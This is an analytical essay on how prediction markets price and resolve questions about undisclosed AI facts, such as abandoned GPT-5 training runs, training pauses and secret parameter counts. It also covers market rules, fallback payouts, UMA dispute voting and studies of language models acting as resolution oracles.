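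In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". This surprised a Manifold user called SaviorofPlant, who thought people commonly believed that GPT-5's training had started in 2023. If both were true, OpenAI must have abandoned an earlier attempt. SaviorofPlant therefore created a market that would resolve YES if a reputable news source, such as the technology publication The Information, indicated that OpenAI had begun a GPT-5 run and dropped it to start the new one. Any reason for dropping it would count, including a problem with the run or a cheaper way to build the model using what OpenAI had learned from GPT-4o.

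One trader objected that nobody would know whether an unnamed run was "for GPT-5". SaviorofPlant replied that GPT-5 here meant a scaled-up version of GPT-4. A report using only a codename could still count if it mentioned that the model had many more parameters than GPT-4 and was the one people would have expected to be called GPT-5.

SaviorofPlant had looked for an earlier claim by OpenAI that a GPT-5 run was in progress and found none. Another trader, RemNi, accepted that OpenAI might have discarded a run but doubted that many people had believed there was one, and did not consider AI enthusiasts on Twitter a good source. SaviorofPlant answered with prices from other Manifold markets. Traders had at one point put the chance of a May 2024 release at 30%, which made sense only if training might have started in 2023. The chance of a release during 2024 had also dropped from 68% to 50% on the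 day of OpenAI's statement, so the news that training had started recently had evidently surprised people.

These prices support the claim that many people on Manifold believed in a 2023 run. They are poor evidence that the run existed, because the traders had no better access to OpenAI's computers than RemNi did, and some may have relied on the same Twitter accounts. RemNi accepted the point about belief and suggested adding the prices to the market's description.

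OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 suggested a simpler explanation. A trader who had just spent Ṁ750 on NO argued that the GPT-4.5 run was already under way in 2023 and was probably what the Twitter accounts had been talking about. In July, SaviorofPlant confirmed that Manifold would not treat a run as abandoned if it had led to a released model. This is a fair reading of "abandoned", but it excludes a case that people might care about. If OpenAI had begun the run intending to call the result GPT-5, found it disappointing and released it under a lower number, the rules would not count the run as abandoned, even though the company had given up on that attempt at GPT-5.

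### What "we find out" does to the price

The market stood at 7% in the second half of 2025, after this ruling, when its creator had not accepted any report. Let *p* be the chance that OpenAI abandoned a run, and *r* the chance that, if it did, a reputable source would report it in the months that remained. The fair price is *p* × *r*, leaving aside mistaken reports, which could also settle the market. The 7% therefore can't be read as the chance that OpenAI abandoned a run.

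A trader who thinks there is a 70% chance that the run existed, and a 10% chance that the press would report it if it did, should value YES at 7 cents. A trader who reverses those two probabilities should value it at 7 cents too. The two have no reason to trade with each other, even though they disagree sharply about whether OpenAI did the run.

A NO resolution would not settle their disagreement either. When the deadline passes without a report, the chance that the run existed becomes

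*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

This takes the first trader from 70% to 68% and the second from 10% to about 3%. The first has learned almost nothing, because she never expected to hear about the run. One participant who bought NO for Ṁ50 commented that an abandoned attempt was unlikely to become known, so he could have made that bet even if he firmly believed OpenAI had abandoned one.

Traders on Manifold could at least see this from the phrase "find out" in the title. Buyers of a Polymarket contract on the company Strategy, unrelated to AI, had less warning. Mint's *How a student's surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes how Hunter Guo, a 20-year-old student in London, bought thousands of contracts that were to pay if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 31 May. The company had disclosed on 1 June that it made such a sale during the previous week, and trading was still open. Polymarket then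 published a note saying that the news had to be out by 11:59 p.m. on 31 May. Guo lost $35,000, even though the sale took place before the deadline.

The same could easily happen with a training run. If OpenAI abandoned a run in 2024 and The Information reported it in February 2026, the Manifold market would already have closed. Rules that set a later deadline for the evidence than for the event would avoid part of the problem, but they wouldn't help if no evidence ever appeared.

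### What Altman's denial proved

In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", a statement Astral Codex Ten linked to a drop in the market. Lying would have been awkward for him because his staff would have known the truth, so the statement is decent evidence that OpenAI was not training a model it internally called GPT-5 that month.

It is much weaker evidence that OpenAI wasn't training something bigger than GPT-4. If the Ṁ750 trader was right, the company worked on such a model at some point in 2023 and later sold it as GPT-4.5. That run may have started after April or already been under way, and Altman's words are true in either case. They also don't cover preparations such as collecting data and testing ideas on smaller models, which can take much of the time before a large run.

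For traders betting on GPT-5's release, though, OpenAI's control over the name made the denial more informative. Polymarket's later rules excluded GPT-4.5, however large it was. Traders mainly needed to know when OpenAI would have a model it was willing to call GPT-5, and Altman had more say in that than anyone. It was sensible to lower their estimates of the chance of an early release, even if they had learned little about what OpenAI was running on its computers.

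OpenAI's May 2024 announcement did not name a model. Traders assumed it referred to GPT-5 and lowered the chance of a GPT-5 release that year.

### Contracts on a pause in training

There are also markets on whether developers will stop training. The most carefully worded example comes from Metaculus and was copied to Manifold as *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. It resolves YES if at least one of the three companies announced before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size, for any length of time, and cited safety reasons.

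Because this question requires an announcement, it is much easier to settle than the one about an abandoned run. But the rules set no size, so a developer could announce a pause on runs larger than any it had planned without changing its plans. A one-day pause would count if the company announced it for safety reasons, but a secret six-month pause would not. The question would also resolve NO if a company stopped one dangerous run while continuing others of the same size. Manifold's copy traded at 12% with 57 traders and at 4% with 59, but neither price is much evidence of how likely a long halt was.

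By October 2026 traders considered a pause far more likely. A Polymarket post put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training before the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The article called this a risk for the makers of chips and data centres, and argued that a pause "of any duration" would affect them first.

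The 40% price alone does not support that conclusion. Polymarket did not specify in its post how long a pause had to last or whether Anthropic had to stop all its training. In August, OpenAI had halted only some internal activities on Astra while it prepared stricter controls. If a similar partial pause at Anthropic was enough for the market to resolve YES, 40% could be a reasonable price and still give chipmakers little to worry about. An investor would need to know the probability of a halt long enough to reduce Anthropic's chip orders, which may be much lower.

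## What did markets say about parameter counts that were never published?

GPT-4's launch on 14 March 2023 settled the bets on its release date but not those on its size, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the number of parameters, along with nearly everything else about how OpenAI built the model. OpenAI had no plan to share the number and cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) rejected the safety explanation. They thought OpenAI kept the design secret because others could copy it.

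### A bet on 500 billion parameters

Polymarket's "Will GPT-4 have 500b+ parameters?" was one of the exchange's first questions about AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, it opened about a month before GPT-4's launch, so probably in February 2023. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so buyers of YES were betting that GPT-4 was almost three times as large. GPT-3's size was already public, so it was reasonable to expect that GPT-4's would be too.

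Orrery's *Will GPT-4 have 500b+ parameters?* lists a "consensus of credible reporting" as its resolution source, so good journalism might have been enough for a YES resolution without OpenAI's cooperation. Polymarket's later contracts on GPT-5's release use such a consensus only as a backup to official information from OpenAI.

Orrery lists a single price for the contract, 50 cents, with no trading volume. Polymarket may have given up and settled the question 50–50, paying 50 cents on every YES and every NO contract, but the price doesn't establish that. A market with no offers to buy or sell could also show 50 cents, since that is halfway between nothing and a dollar, and so could one whose last trade happened at that price. Orrery includes a warning that old prices are not outcomes. When it has a record of Polymarket settling a contract, as with the one on a GPT-5 announcement in late 2024,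 it normally marks the page as resolved and shows the exchange's own status. The GPT-4 card has no such mark.

The card's commentary doesn't help, because it describes a rise of 0.0 points and suggests that traders may be responding to new information. A single price also can't show how traders reacted to the launch or to the leaks that followed, so one can only work out how they should have reacted.

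### The leaks of 2023

The news site Semafor published the first figure in March 2023, reporting that GPT-4 had one trillion parameters. It cited eight anonymous sources, as The Decoder relayed. In June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said the model had eight parts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. In July, a paid report by Patel and Wong's firm, SemiAnalysis, leaked onto Twitter. It put the total at about 1.8 trillion, in 16 parts of about 111 billion each, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

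These accounts differ by almost a factor of two on the total parameter count, and they also differ on how OpenAI had divided the model up. Neither difference affects a contract with a threshold of 500 billion, because every reported total is at least twice that. If traders had considered the reports credible, YES should have been close to a dollar by mid-July.

A holder of NO could still have objected that several reports of one rumour don't make a consensus. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the programming library PyTorch, replied to Hotz that he might have heard the same thing, and that people were sharing such information but didn't want to say it publicly. Hotz, Chintala and SemiAnalysis may all have relied on the same few people. Later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed a slide that mentioned a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters. Many viewers took this to be GPT-4,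 but Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* noted that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the leaked figure.

The likely effect of the leaks is easier to see on Metaculus, which ran two questions on GPT-4's size. *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* (Metaculus, 2020) took forecasts from July 2020 to July 2021, long before there was anything to leak. Its 110 forecasters had a median of 3.6 trillion, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 1.4 to 8.9 trillion, a factor of six. *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* (RyanBeck, 2022) opened at the end of December 2022 and stayed open through the leaks. Its 70 forecasters ended with a median of 1.765 trillion, almost exactly eight times 220 billion, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 1.678 to 1.849 trillion, a range of about 10%.

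Without the leaks, outsiders' estimates could be far off. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated the model's size at about 17 trillion parameters, using a graph in OpenAI's report and the published scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy to its size and training data. But a model of that size would have needed some 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, about 60 times what was available for GPT-3. The paper treats this result as implausible and suggests that OpenAI used a different kind of architecture, which the leaks, if accurate, confirm.

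Forecasters didn't apply the leaks everywhere. Barnett (2022), in *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*, asked how much computation went into training GPT-4, and 24 forecasters had a median of 3.9 billion petaFLOPs, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The SemiAnalysis leak had the model learning from 13 trillion tokens and using about 222 billion parameters on each. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter used and token, which gives

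6 × (222 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵,

more than four times the median. Perhaps few of the 24 came back to update their forecasts.

Metaculus resolved all three questions as Ambiguous, so it scored nobody. The site lists a resolution date of 1 January 2023 for the 2020 question, before GPT-4 was released, so OpenAI's silence about the finished model can't have been the reason for that resolution. RyanBeck's question was resolved as Ambiguous in January 2025, almost two years after GPT-4's launch. Its narrow range therefore shows how much forecasters trusted a leak, but nobody has been able to check whether the leak deserved that trust.

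### Which parameters count?

GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters on every token. Dense models become slow and expensive to run as they grow, because the computer has to load every parameter from memory for each token it produces. Patel and Wong calculated that even a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, the best then available, could not run a one-trillion-parameter dense model at 33 tokens a second, the speed they considered comfortable for all users.

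A mixture-of-experts model avoids most of this work. Much of its network consists of parts called experts, and a small additional network selects which ones to use for each token. In the design SemiAnalysis described, GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters in total and uses two of its 16 experts at a time. Those two experts have about 222 billion parameters between them.

Polymarket's threshold of 500 billion lies between those two numbers, so even someone who accepts every detail of the leak gets YES by counting every parameter and NO by counting only the active ones. The question was whether GPT-4 would "have" 500 billion parameters, which favours the total, and people usually quote the total as a model's size. Still, a trader who bet on NO could argue for the active count.

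The same ambiguity affects the GPT-5 markets. Mira created Manifold's market on whether GPT-5 has more than one trillion parameters. A trader called FergusArgyll asked her how she would count them in a mixture-of-experts model. She replied that the market depends on reporting, so a journalist or an OpenAI employee would decide how to count. She expected them to report all the numbers that training adjusts and the finished model keeps. That includes experts that aren't used for a given token, but not temporary values that the training software stores.

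### GPT-5 on Manifold

Three Manifold markets give a rough picture of what traders thought about GPT-5's size.

| Does GPT-5 have … | Chance of YES | Traders | Date of price | Proof required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1 trillion parameters? | 93% | 54 | May 2026 | Official source |
| more than 100 trillion parameters? | 15% | 14 | April 2025 | Official source |
| fewer parameters than GPT-4? | 28% | 109 | March 2026 | None stated |

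Mira's rules for Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* require the number to come from OpenAI or Microsoft, from a current or former executive of either company, or from a current or former employee who worked directly on GPT-5. A journalist's report also counts if the information clearly comes from one of these sources and is not a rumour. The GPT-4 leaks would probably have failed this test, because Hotz worked for neither company and Semafor's eight sources were anonymous. A former engineer who had worked directly on GPT-5 could satisfy the rules by mentioning the number on a podcast, even without OpenAI's approval.

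The rules also count only the first release of GPT-5. They exclude any smaller model that OpenAI distils from it (trains to imitate it) and any larger version released later. If OpenAI announces several versions together, any of them counts. The market on 100 trillion parameters copies these rules.

In June 2025, two months before GPT-5 came out, Manifold's one-trillion-parameter market stood at 87% with 51 traders. The launch did not settle the market, and by May 2026 it was at 93% with only three more traders. Mira had set it to stay open until 2030 because OpenAI had said, when it announced GPT-4, that it would not share details of the architecture.

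Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?* is the most popular of the three and has the worst rules. They are a single sentence applying the question to OpenAI's next big model after GPT-4, "whatever its called", with no mention of proof or of whether to count total or active parameters. After GPT-4.5 came out, a trader asked whether it counted, then noticed that the market's creator had deleted their account.

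The discussion beneath it is much better than the rules. SaviorofPlant, who had created the market on an abandoned GPT-5 run, thought YES was very likely because OpenAI had built GPT-5 by further training a fairly small model, probably GPT-4o, which it had already used as the basis for its reasoning models. OpenAI also charged developers much less for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4, and a smaller model is cheaper to run.

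Another trader, ChinmayTheMathGuy, looked at the same prices and guessed that GPT-5 was larger than GPT-4, at two to three trillion parameters. He thought OpenAI had made the model sparser, so that it used perhaps one parameter in 32 or 64 at a time, compared with about one in eight for GPT-4. This would explain the low prices equally well, because what a developer charges depends on the cost of running the model, which depends largely on its active parameters. API prices are therefore decent evidence of the active count but poor evidence of the total.

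ChaosIsALadder argued from training costs instead. He estimated that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120B, an open model with many small experts, for less than $4 million, so a version scaled up to 1,750 billion parameters would cost about $100 million. He thought OpenAI had surely spent more than that on GPT-5. Bayesian, who wrote the o4 question, disagreed and put the chance that GPT-5 had more parameters than GPT-4 at around even, leaning towards fewer. OpenAI could have afforded a larger model, but it may not have wanted one, because a larger model also costs more to serve to hundreds of millions of users.

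A third person in the discussion asked whether he was right to assume that the market would never resolve. Another trader answered that he might be right, although details might leak.

### What a contract on a secret is worth

That exchange matters for the price because a trader has to consider the model's size, the chance that the size becomes public, and what the contract pays if it doesn't.

Let *d* be the chance of disclosure, meaning that evidence good enough for the rules appears in time. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is YES if there is disclosure, and let *f* be the fallback, the amount a YES contract pays if there is none. With probability *d* the contract is worth *p* on average, and with probability 1 − *d* it pays *f*. A fair price is therefore

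price = *d* × *p* + (1 − *d*) × *f*.

Suppose traders are 90% sure that a model is above some threshold but see only a 20% chance that anyone will prove whether it is. If YES pays 50 cents without proof, it is worth 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = $0.58. If it pays nothing without proof, it is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = $0.18. The traders' opinion is the same in both cases, but a reader who treated the prices as probabilities would see a slight lean towards YES in the first and strong doubt in the second. The market on the abandoned training run used the second rule.

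With a fallback of 50 cents, the price can't move far from the middle. At *d* = 0.2 it has to lie between 40 cents, if traders are sure of NO, and 60 cents, if they are sure of YES. Solving the formula for *p* gives

*p* = 0.5 + (price − 0.5) / *d*,

so a reader who sees 58 cents and correctly guesses that *d* is 0.2 recovers the 90%. One who guesses 0.16 gets 100%. As *d* approaches zero, the price approaches 50 cents whatever anyone believes. If Polymarket's traders expected a 50–50 settlement and no further evidence that would count, then 50 cents was the right price for the GPT-4 contract, even if every one of them was certain that the model had 1.8 trillion parameters.

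Under N/A resolution, traders get their money back if nobody learns the answer. Someone who buys at a price *q* expects to gain *p* − *q* if there is disclosure and exactly nothing otherwise, for an expected profit of

*d* × (*p* − *q*) + (1 − *d*) × 0.

This is zero for any *d* when *q* = *p*, so the fair price under an N/A rule is *p*, the chance of YES if the answer becomes public.

Under the N/A rule, however, traders have little reason to correct a bad price when disclosure is unlikely, because *d* multiplies the whole profit. For example, the price on Manifold for GPT-5 having more than 100 trillion parameters was 15%. A trader who thinks the true chance is 1% can buy NO at 85 and expects to make 14 on each contract if the number is published. If the chance of publication is 20%, her expected gain is 2.8 on a stake of 85, or about 3%, and she may have to wait until 2030 for it. Mira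 pointed out that Manifold lends traders mana against their positions, which makes a long wait easier to bear. Even so, few people would seek out such a bet, and a price of 15% can easily persist in a market with 14 traders.

### Which fallback do traders expect?

It would help if the rules stated how a market resolves when the parameter count is never published. Mira's rules provide for N/A if OpenAI disappears or never releases GPT-5, but not if OpenAI releases the model and keeps its size secret. Mira mentions N/A as a possible resolution in the absence of information only in a comment. A strict reader of the rules might instead expect NO, since they require official confirmation.

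The price suggests that traders don't expect this. If the fallback were zero, a price of 93% would make sense only if disclosure were at least 93% likely, which is hard to believe of a company that had kept GPT-4's size secret for three years. Traders probably expect either a refund or for Mira to resolve YES on weaker evidence than her rules require.

Manifold's *Which LLM has more parameters?* (2025) compares GPT-4.5 with Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and resolves when people generally know which is larger. The creator deliberately left open what happens if they still don't know by 2030. The creator will either cancel the market or, if there is strong but inconclusive evidence, resolve it to a probability, in which case YES contracts pay that fraction of their full value. The market price for GPT-4.5 rose from 54% in April 2025 to 91% in October. These rules gave traders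 a reason to keep trading even if they didn't expect either company to publish anything, because they could profit from correctly guessing what the creator would find persuasive.

Markets are sometimes cancelled because nobody cares enough to find the answer. Manifold's *Is code-davinci-002 just the largest non-GPT-4 model*, which had three traders, was about another detail of OpenAI's models and was to resolve when its creator was more than 90% confident. The creator became inactive. A participant posted a long analysis, apparently written by a chatbot, that recommended YES, and a user called Stralor then cancelled the market because finding an answer didn't seem worth the effort. The market on whether GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4 has 109 traders, but its creator is also absent, so it could end the same way.

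### When disclosure depends on the answer

If a market resolves N/A when the answer is never published, its fair price is the chance of YES given that the answer is published. This equals the overall chance of YES only if the developer is equally likely to publish the answer whether it is YES or NO.

Suppose that traders give a model a 70% chance of being large. The developer would publish the size 10% of the time if the model is large, perhaps because that would tell investors how much it costs to run. If the model is small, the developer would publish 40% of the time, to show off how much it can do with so little. Now imagine 1,000 such cases. In 700 the model is large, and the developer publishes in 70 of them. In 300 the model is small, and the developer publishes in 120. Of the 190 published sizes, only 70 are large, so

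*p* = 70 / 190 ≈ 0.37.

A market with an N/A rule should therefore trade at 37%, even though all its traders think the model is probably large. The other fallback rules don't produce a price of 70% either.

| If the size stays secret, YES pays | Fair price of YES | Traders' actual belief |
|---|---|---|
| the stake back (N/A) | 37 cents | 70% |
| 50 cents | 47.5 cents | 70% |
| nothing | 7 cents | 70% |

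The model is large in 630 of the 810 cases without publication, so the longer the developer goes without publishing the count, the closer the estimated probability of a large model should move to 78%. The price under an N/A rule need not move with it, because those cases end in refunds.

If the developer likes to boast about size, the error is in the opposite direction. With the two publication rates swapped, the developer publishes parameter counts for 280 large models and 30 small ones, and *p* is 90%.

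It's hard to say which case is closer to the truth. DeepMind published the size of Chinchilla, whose achievement was to outperform much larger systems with only 70 billion parameters. GPT-3 impressed people with its large size, 175 billion parameters. Anyone who downloads OpenAI's open models can see their sizes. Mira's rules also accept former employees as sources, and their reasons for talking may have nothing to do with how impressive the number is.

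The odds implied by the market price equal the odds traders believe in, multiplied by the publication rate for sizes above one trillion divided by the rate for smaller sizes. A price of 93% implies odds of about 13 to 1 for YES. If sizes above one trillion are a quarter as likely to be published as smaller ones, traders believe the odds are 53 to 1, or 98%. If they are four times as likely to be published, traders believe the odds are 3.3 to 1, or 77%. So even with a strong bias in either direction, traders think GPT-5 probably has more than a trillion parameters. A price near the middle is much more sensitive to these biases. At 50%, the same two would imply a belief of 80% or 20%.

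### Official silence and outside estimates in 2026

Three years after GPT-4, researchers were still estimating the sizes of the leading models from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the September launch, has more than 70 pages, about one of which covers the model's data and training. A month earlier, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, relayed a rumour from social media that Astra has ten trillion parameters. The same account wrongly claimed that OpenAI would release the model in August. The article compares Astra's supposed ten trillion with 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, a figure that is also unconfirmed.

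The most ambitious outside estimates come from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which assumes that a model needs parameters to store facts. The researchers tested 93 open models of known size on factual questions and found that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of size. They then gave closed models the same test and used this relationship to estimate their sizes. The estimates were about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, 3.5 trillion for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 3.0 trillion for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

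These figures are very uncertain. The 90% range for Gemini 2.5 Pro runs from 0.94 to 9.6 trillion parameters, a factor of ten. The curve also turns small differences in score into large differences in size. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%, and Claude Sonnet 5, at an estimated 584 billion parameters, scored 68.2%. Between those scores, each additional percentage point raises the estimated size by about 16%. A model whose training data contained more of the facts on the test would therefore appear larger. For this reason, the paper describes its results as "effective knowledge capacity", meaning how large an open model would have to be to get the same score.

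*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates only a minimum size for each of 21 closed models, based on how much well-known text the model has memorised. Among OpenAI's models, the highest minimum was 217 billion parameters, for GPT-5.3's chat version, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were all at 111 billion. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a minimum of 405 billion, up from 104 billion for the previous generation. The paper treats the identical results for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 as a sign of a strict ceiling on size, but this doesn't follow, because models with the same minimum could have 150 billion and five trillion parameters.

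Neither paper could settle Mira's market, because neither is an official source. Both are compatible with GPT-5 having more than a trillion parameters, but the minimums they give are far too low to confirm it. The papers might matter more for a contract with Polymarket's old wording, if other researchers repeated the estimates and the press accepted them.

### What traders believed about GPT-5

Taken at face value, the Manifold prices can be combined into a forecast, as with a date ladder. If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, then in spring 2026 traders saw a 7% chance that GPT-5 has at most one trillion, a 21% chance that it is between one trillion and GPT-4's size, and a 72% chance that it is at least as large as GPT-4. ChinmayTheMathGuy's guess of two to three trillion would be fairly typical under this forecast.

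Only the first of these numbers deserves much confidence. The other two depend on the 28% price from the market without a fallback. If its traders expect a refund when nobody learns the answer, 28% is a fair summary of their views, apart from any bias in what gets published. If they expect it to resolve NO in that case and see a 30% chance of disclosure by the deadline, the same price means they are 93% sure GPT-5 is the smaller model. The price alone doesn't rule this out, but the comments make it unlikely as an account of the whole market, since several traders argued sincerely for a larger GPT-5.

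The 15% probability of more than 100 trillion parameters is even less informative. One commenter on Manifold's *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* thought that OpenAI's models had grown about tenfold per generation, which would put GPT-5 at around 18 trillion, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. The outside estimate for GPT-5.5 is about a twentieth of 100 trillion, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* treats that model as a real increase in size over earlier versions of GPT-5. The market was probably at 15% because traders could earn so little by correcting it.

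SaviorofPlant suspected that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 used the same underlying model as GPT-5, because OpenAI had released them so quickly, but didn't create a market on the question because they saw no hope of learning the parameter counts soon. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* later compared the models' patterns of answers and concluded that OpenAI had retrained each version.

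## Who decides the result, and how can a question survive a silent developer?

On Manifold, the person who writes a question usually has to settle it too, so SaviorofPlant had good reason not to ask about a number they never expected to learn. Other sites leave the decision to their staff or to a vote. The method matters mainly when the evidence is late or ambiguous, and no method can uncover what a developer keeps secret.

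### Creators and staff

In Manifold's early days, according to an old FAQ, the site did nothing if a creator resolved a market wrongly or not at all, and users were supposed to avoid markets whose creators they distrusted. When a creator cancelled a market, Manifold took back even the profits of traders who had already sold, so someone who had bought at 30% and sold at 60% lost the gain.

Under Manifold's later *Guidance for running a market*, creators must clarify criteria that are too vague or that events have overtaken, and they may not exploit loopholes in their own markets. Further guidance from Manifold lets other people resolve a creator's market in some cases if the result is obvious. This rarely helps when the answer is secret. For example, the creator of the market on whether GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4 has left, but the answer isn't obvious to anyone who could resolve it.

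Some creators publish their own rules. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, resolves a market early if it trades above 95% or below 5%, he agrees with the price, and the remaining doubt mostly reflects traders' reluctance to lock up mana. For multi-year markets, his limits are 90% and 10%. He makes an exception for markets that could still end in N/A, which would include Mira's market on whether GPT-5 has more than a trillion parameters, at 93% with almost four years to go.

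On Metaculus the staff decide the result, and they can declare a question ambiguous, as they did with the three questions about GPT-4. Kalshi also settles its own contracts. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, class this as settlement by a trusted operator. An operator can interpret all kinds of questions and correct honest mistakes and attempts at manipulation, but its staff have to look at every market. Customers also have to trust the exchange to read its own rules fairly.

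### Bonds, disputes and votes

Polymarket leaves the decision to an outside oracle, which reports outcomes to a market. Its oracle is UMA, a blockchain protocol whose token holders decide the outcome as a last resort. According to the May 2026 version of Polymarket's *Resolution*, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the market resolves and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.

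A first dispute leads to a second proposal. If someone disputes that one too, the question goes to UMA's token holders. After one or two days of debate on Discord, they vote for about 48 hours. The whole process takes four to six days. Besides YES and NO, voters can decide that the proposal came too early or that neither answer applies. If they decide that neither applies, every contract pays 50 cents.

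The winner of a dispute recovers the bond and receives half of the loser's. Someone who disputes a proposal and has a probability *q* of winning the vote therefore expects to gain

*q* × $375 − (1 − *q*) × $750,

which is positive only if *q* is above two thirds. A bystander should leave a proposal alone unless it is probably wrong. But a trader who holds 10,000 contracts that the proposal would make worthless has much more to gain. With only a 10% chance of winning, disputing is worth $1,000 to her on average and costs about $640 in expected losses on the bond. Some disputes will therefore come from people who expect to lose.

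OpenZeppelin, a firm that audits blockchain code, describes a newer connection between Polymarket and UMA in which the bond and the two-hour period can vary within a set range and a single dispute leads straight to a vote. In October 2026 Polymarket also began testing a system that can take results from UMA, the data service Chainlink or other sources. The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) gave 2 November as the tentative date for moving new markets to it. An automatic feed works well for the price of bitcoin, but it can't determine whether people recognise a model as the successor to GPT-5.

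### Who the voters are

Token holders who vote against the majority can lose part of their stake, so they have an incentive to predict how others will vote. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, compares this to a beauty contest in which judges try to pick the other judges' favourite. Voting usually works because the truth is the most obvious answer to agree on. It can fail if large holders visibly support a wrong answer early in the vote. At the time of the survey, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes, and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a result.

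The voters may also have money in the markets they judge. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reported that a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a stake in the outcome. Bloomberg found that 230 contracts, with more than $1 billion in trading, went through the dispute process in April 2026, up from 79 contracts six months earlier. It also found that nine anonymous wallets dominated the voting. According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, Bloomberg found that these wallets almost always voted together and for the winning side.

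This pattern isn't necessarily as bad as it looks. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges in their data arose because someone had proposed a result before the market was due to resolve, and honest voters would all give the same answer to those and win. The concentration matters in the hard cases, where a few anonymous people can decide the result and may profit from it. In March 2025, UMA's voters accepted YES on a contract about a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States, although the countries had not reached a qualifying agreement.

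Liu and colleagues describe how such an attack could make money. Once the true outcome is clear, contracts on the other side cost almost nothing. An attacker could buy many of them and then vote to make each worth a dollar. Liu and colleagues propose opening a vote on a market only if the stake needed to control the vote is at least as large as the possible gain. A second body would review suspicious results and confiscate the stakes of dishonest voters, while honest voters would receive a reward for checking the evidence. In a simulation with data from Polymarket and UMA, a reward of up to about $120 was enough for 99% of the markets that met the stake condition, under mid-range assumptions about the cost of checking. According to DeFi Rate, Polymarket and UMA's developers had their own plans to improve or replace the voting process, but these are on hold.

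### Could language models settle disputes, or predict them?

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, a paper from May 2026, proposes using language models as a layer between automatic feeds and human votes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested how well models would do this job. They searched 140,582 Polymarket events up to October 2025 and found 558 in which someone had disputed a proposed result. Trading volume in these markets was about $972 million.

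The researchers used the 259 of the 558 that had reached a final resolution. They asked five models to search the web and settle each one three times, and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official result in 232 cases, or 89.6%. Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did almost as well, while GPT-4o matched 78% and its search version 71%.

These figures probably overstate how well the models perform. The paper treats the 259 results as the outcomes of UMA votes, but a market with only one dispute can resolve without a vote if nobody challenges the second proposal. The paper's example of a typical sequence has just one dispute. Wen and colleagues also told the models to use only information from before the decision, but a model searching the web may fail to do that. Agreement with UMA is also a poor measure of correctness when people suspect UMA was wrong.

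The models were much worse at predicting disputes from the rules alone. In a test with 549 disputed and 549 undisputed events, where guessing would score 50%, the best model scored 57% and GPT-4o scored 40%. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes mostly come from confusing events and late or conflicting reports rather than from bad wording.

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, studied a far larger sample and found that wording does matter a little. Traders disputed 1,634 of the 529,408 Polymarket contracts with a usable record, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.08% among contracts that take their result from a price feed on the blockchain and 1.01% among those with no identifiable source. The odds of a dispute also rose by 23% for each additional school grade of reading difficulty in a contract's rules.

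The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because it is possible to identify risky kinds of contract without being able to predict which individual contracts will be disputed. A statistical model that used everything known at launch ranked a disputed contract as riskier than an undisputed one 78% of the time, but even in the riskiest 5% of contracts, only about 1.7% ended in a dispute.

Mahrous and Di Pietro found that contracts with a clause for unusual cases had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute, presumably because people write such clauses when they expect problems. Among contracts with these clauses, those that covered more cases had fewer disputes. These are only correlations, but they give no reason to leave a fallback out of a question about an unpublished number.

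### A sale in May, disclosed in June

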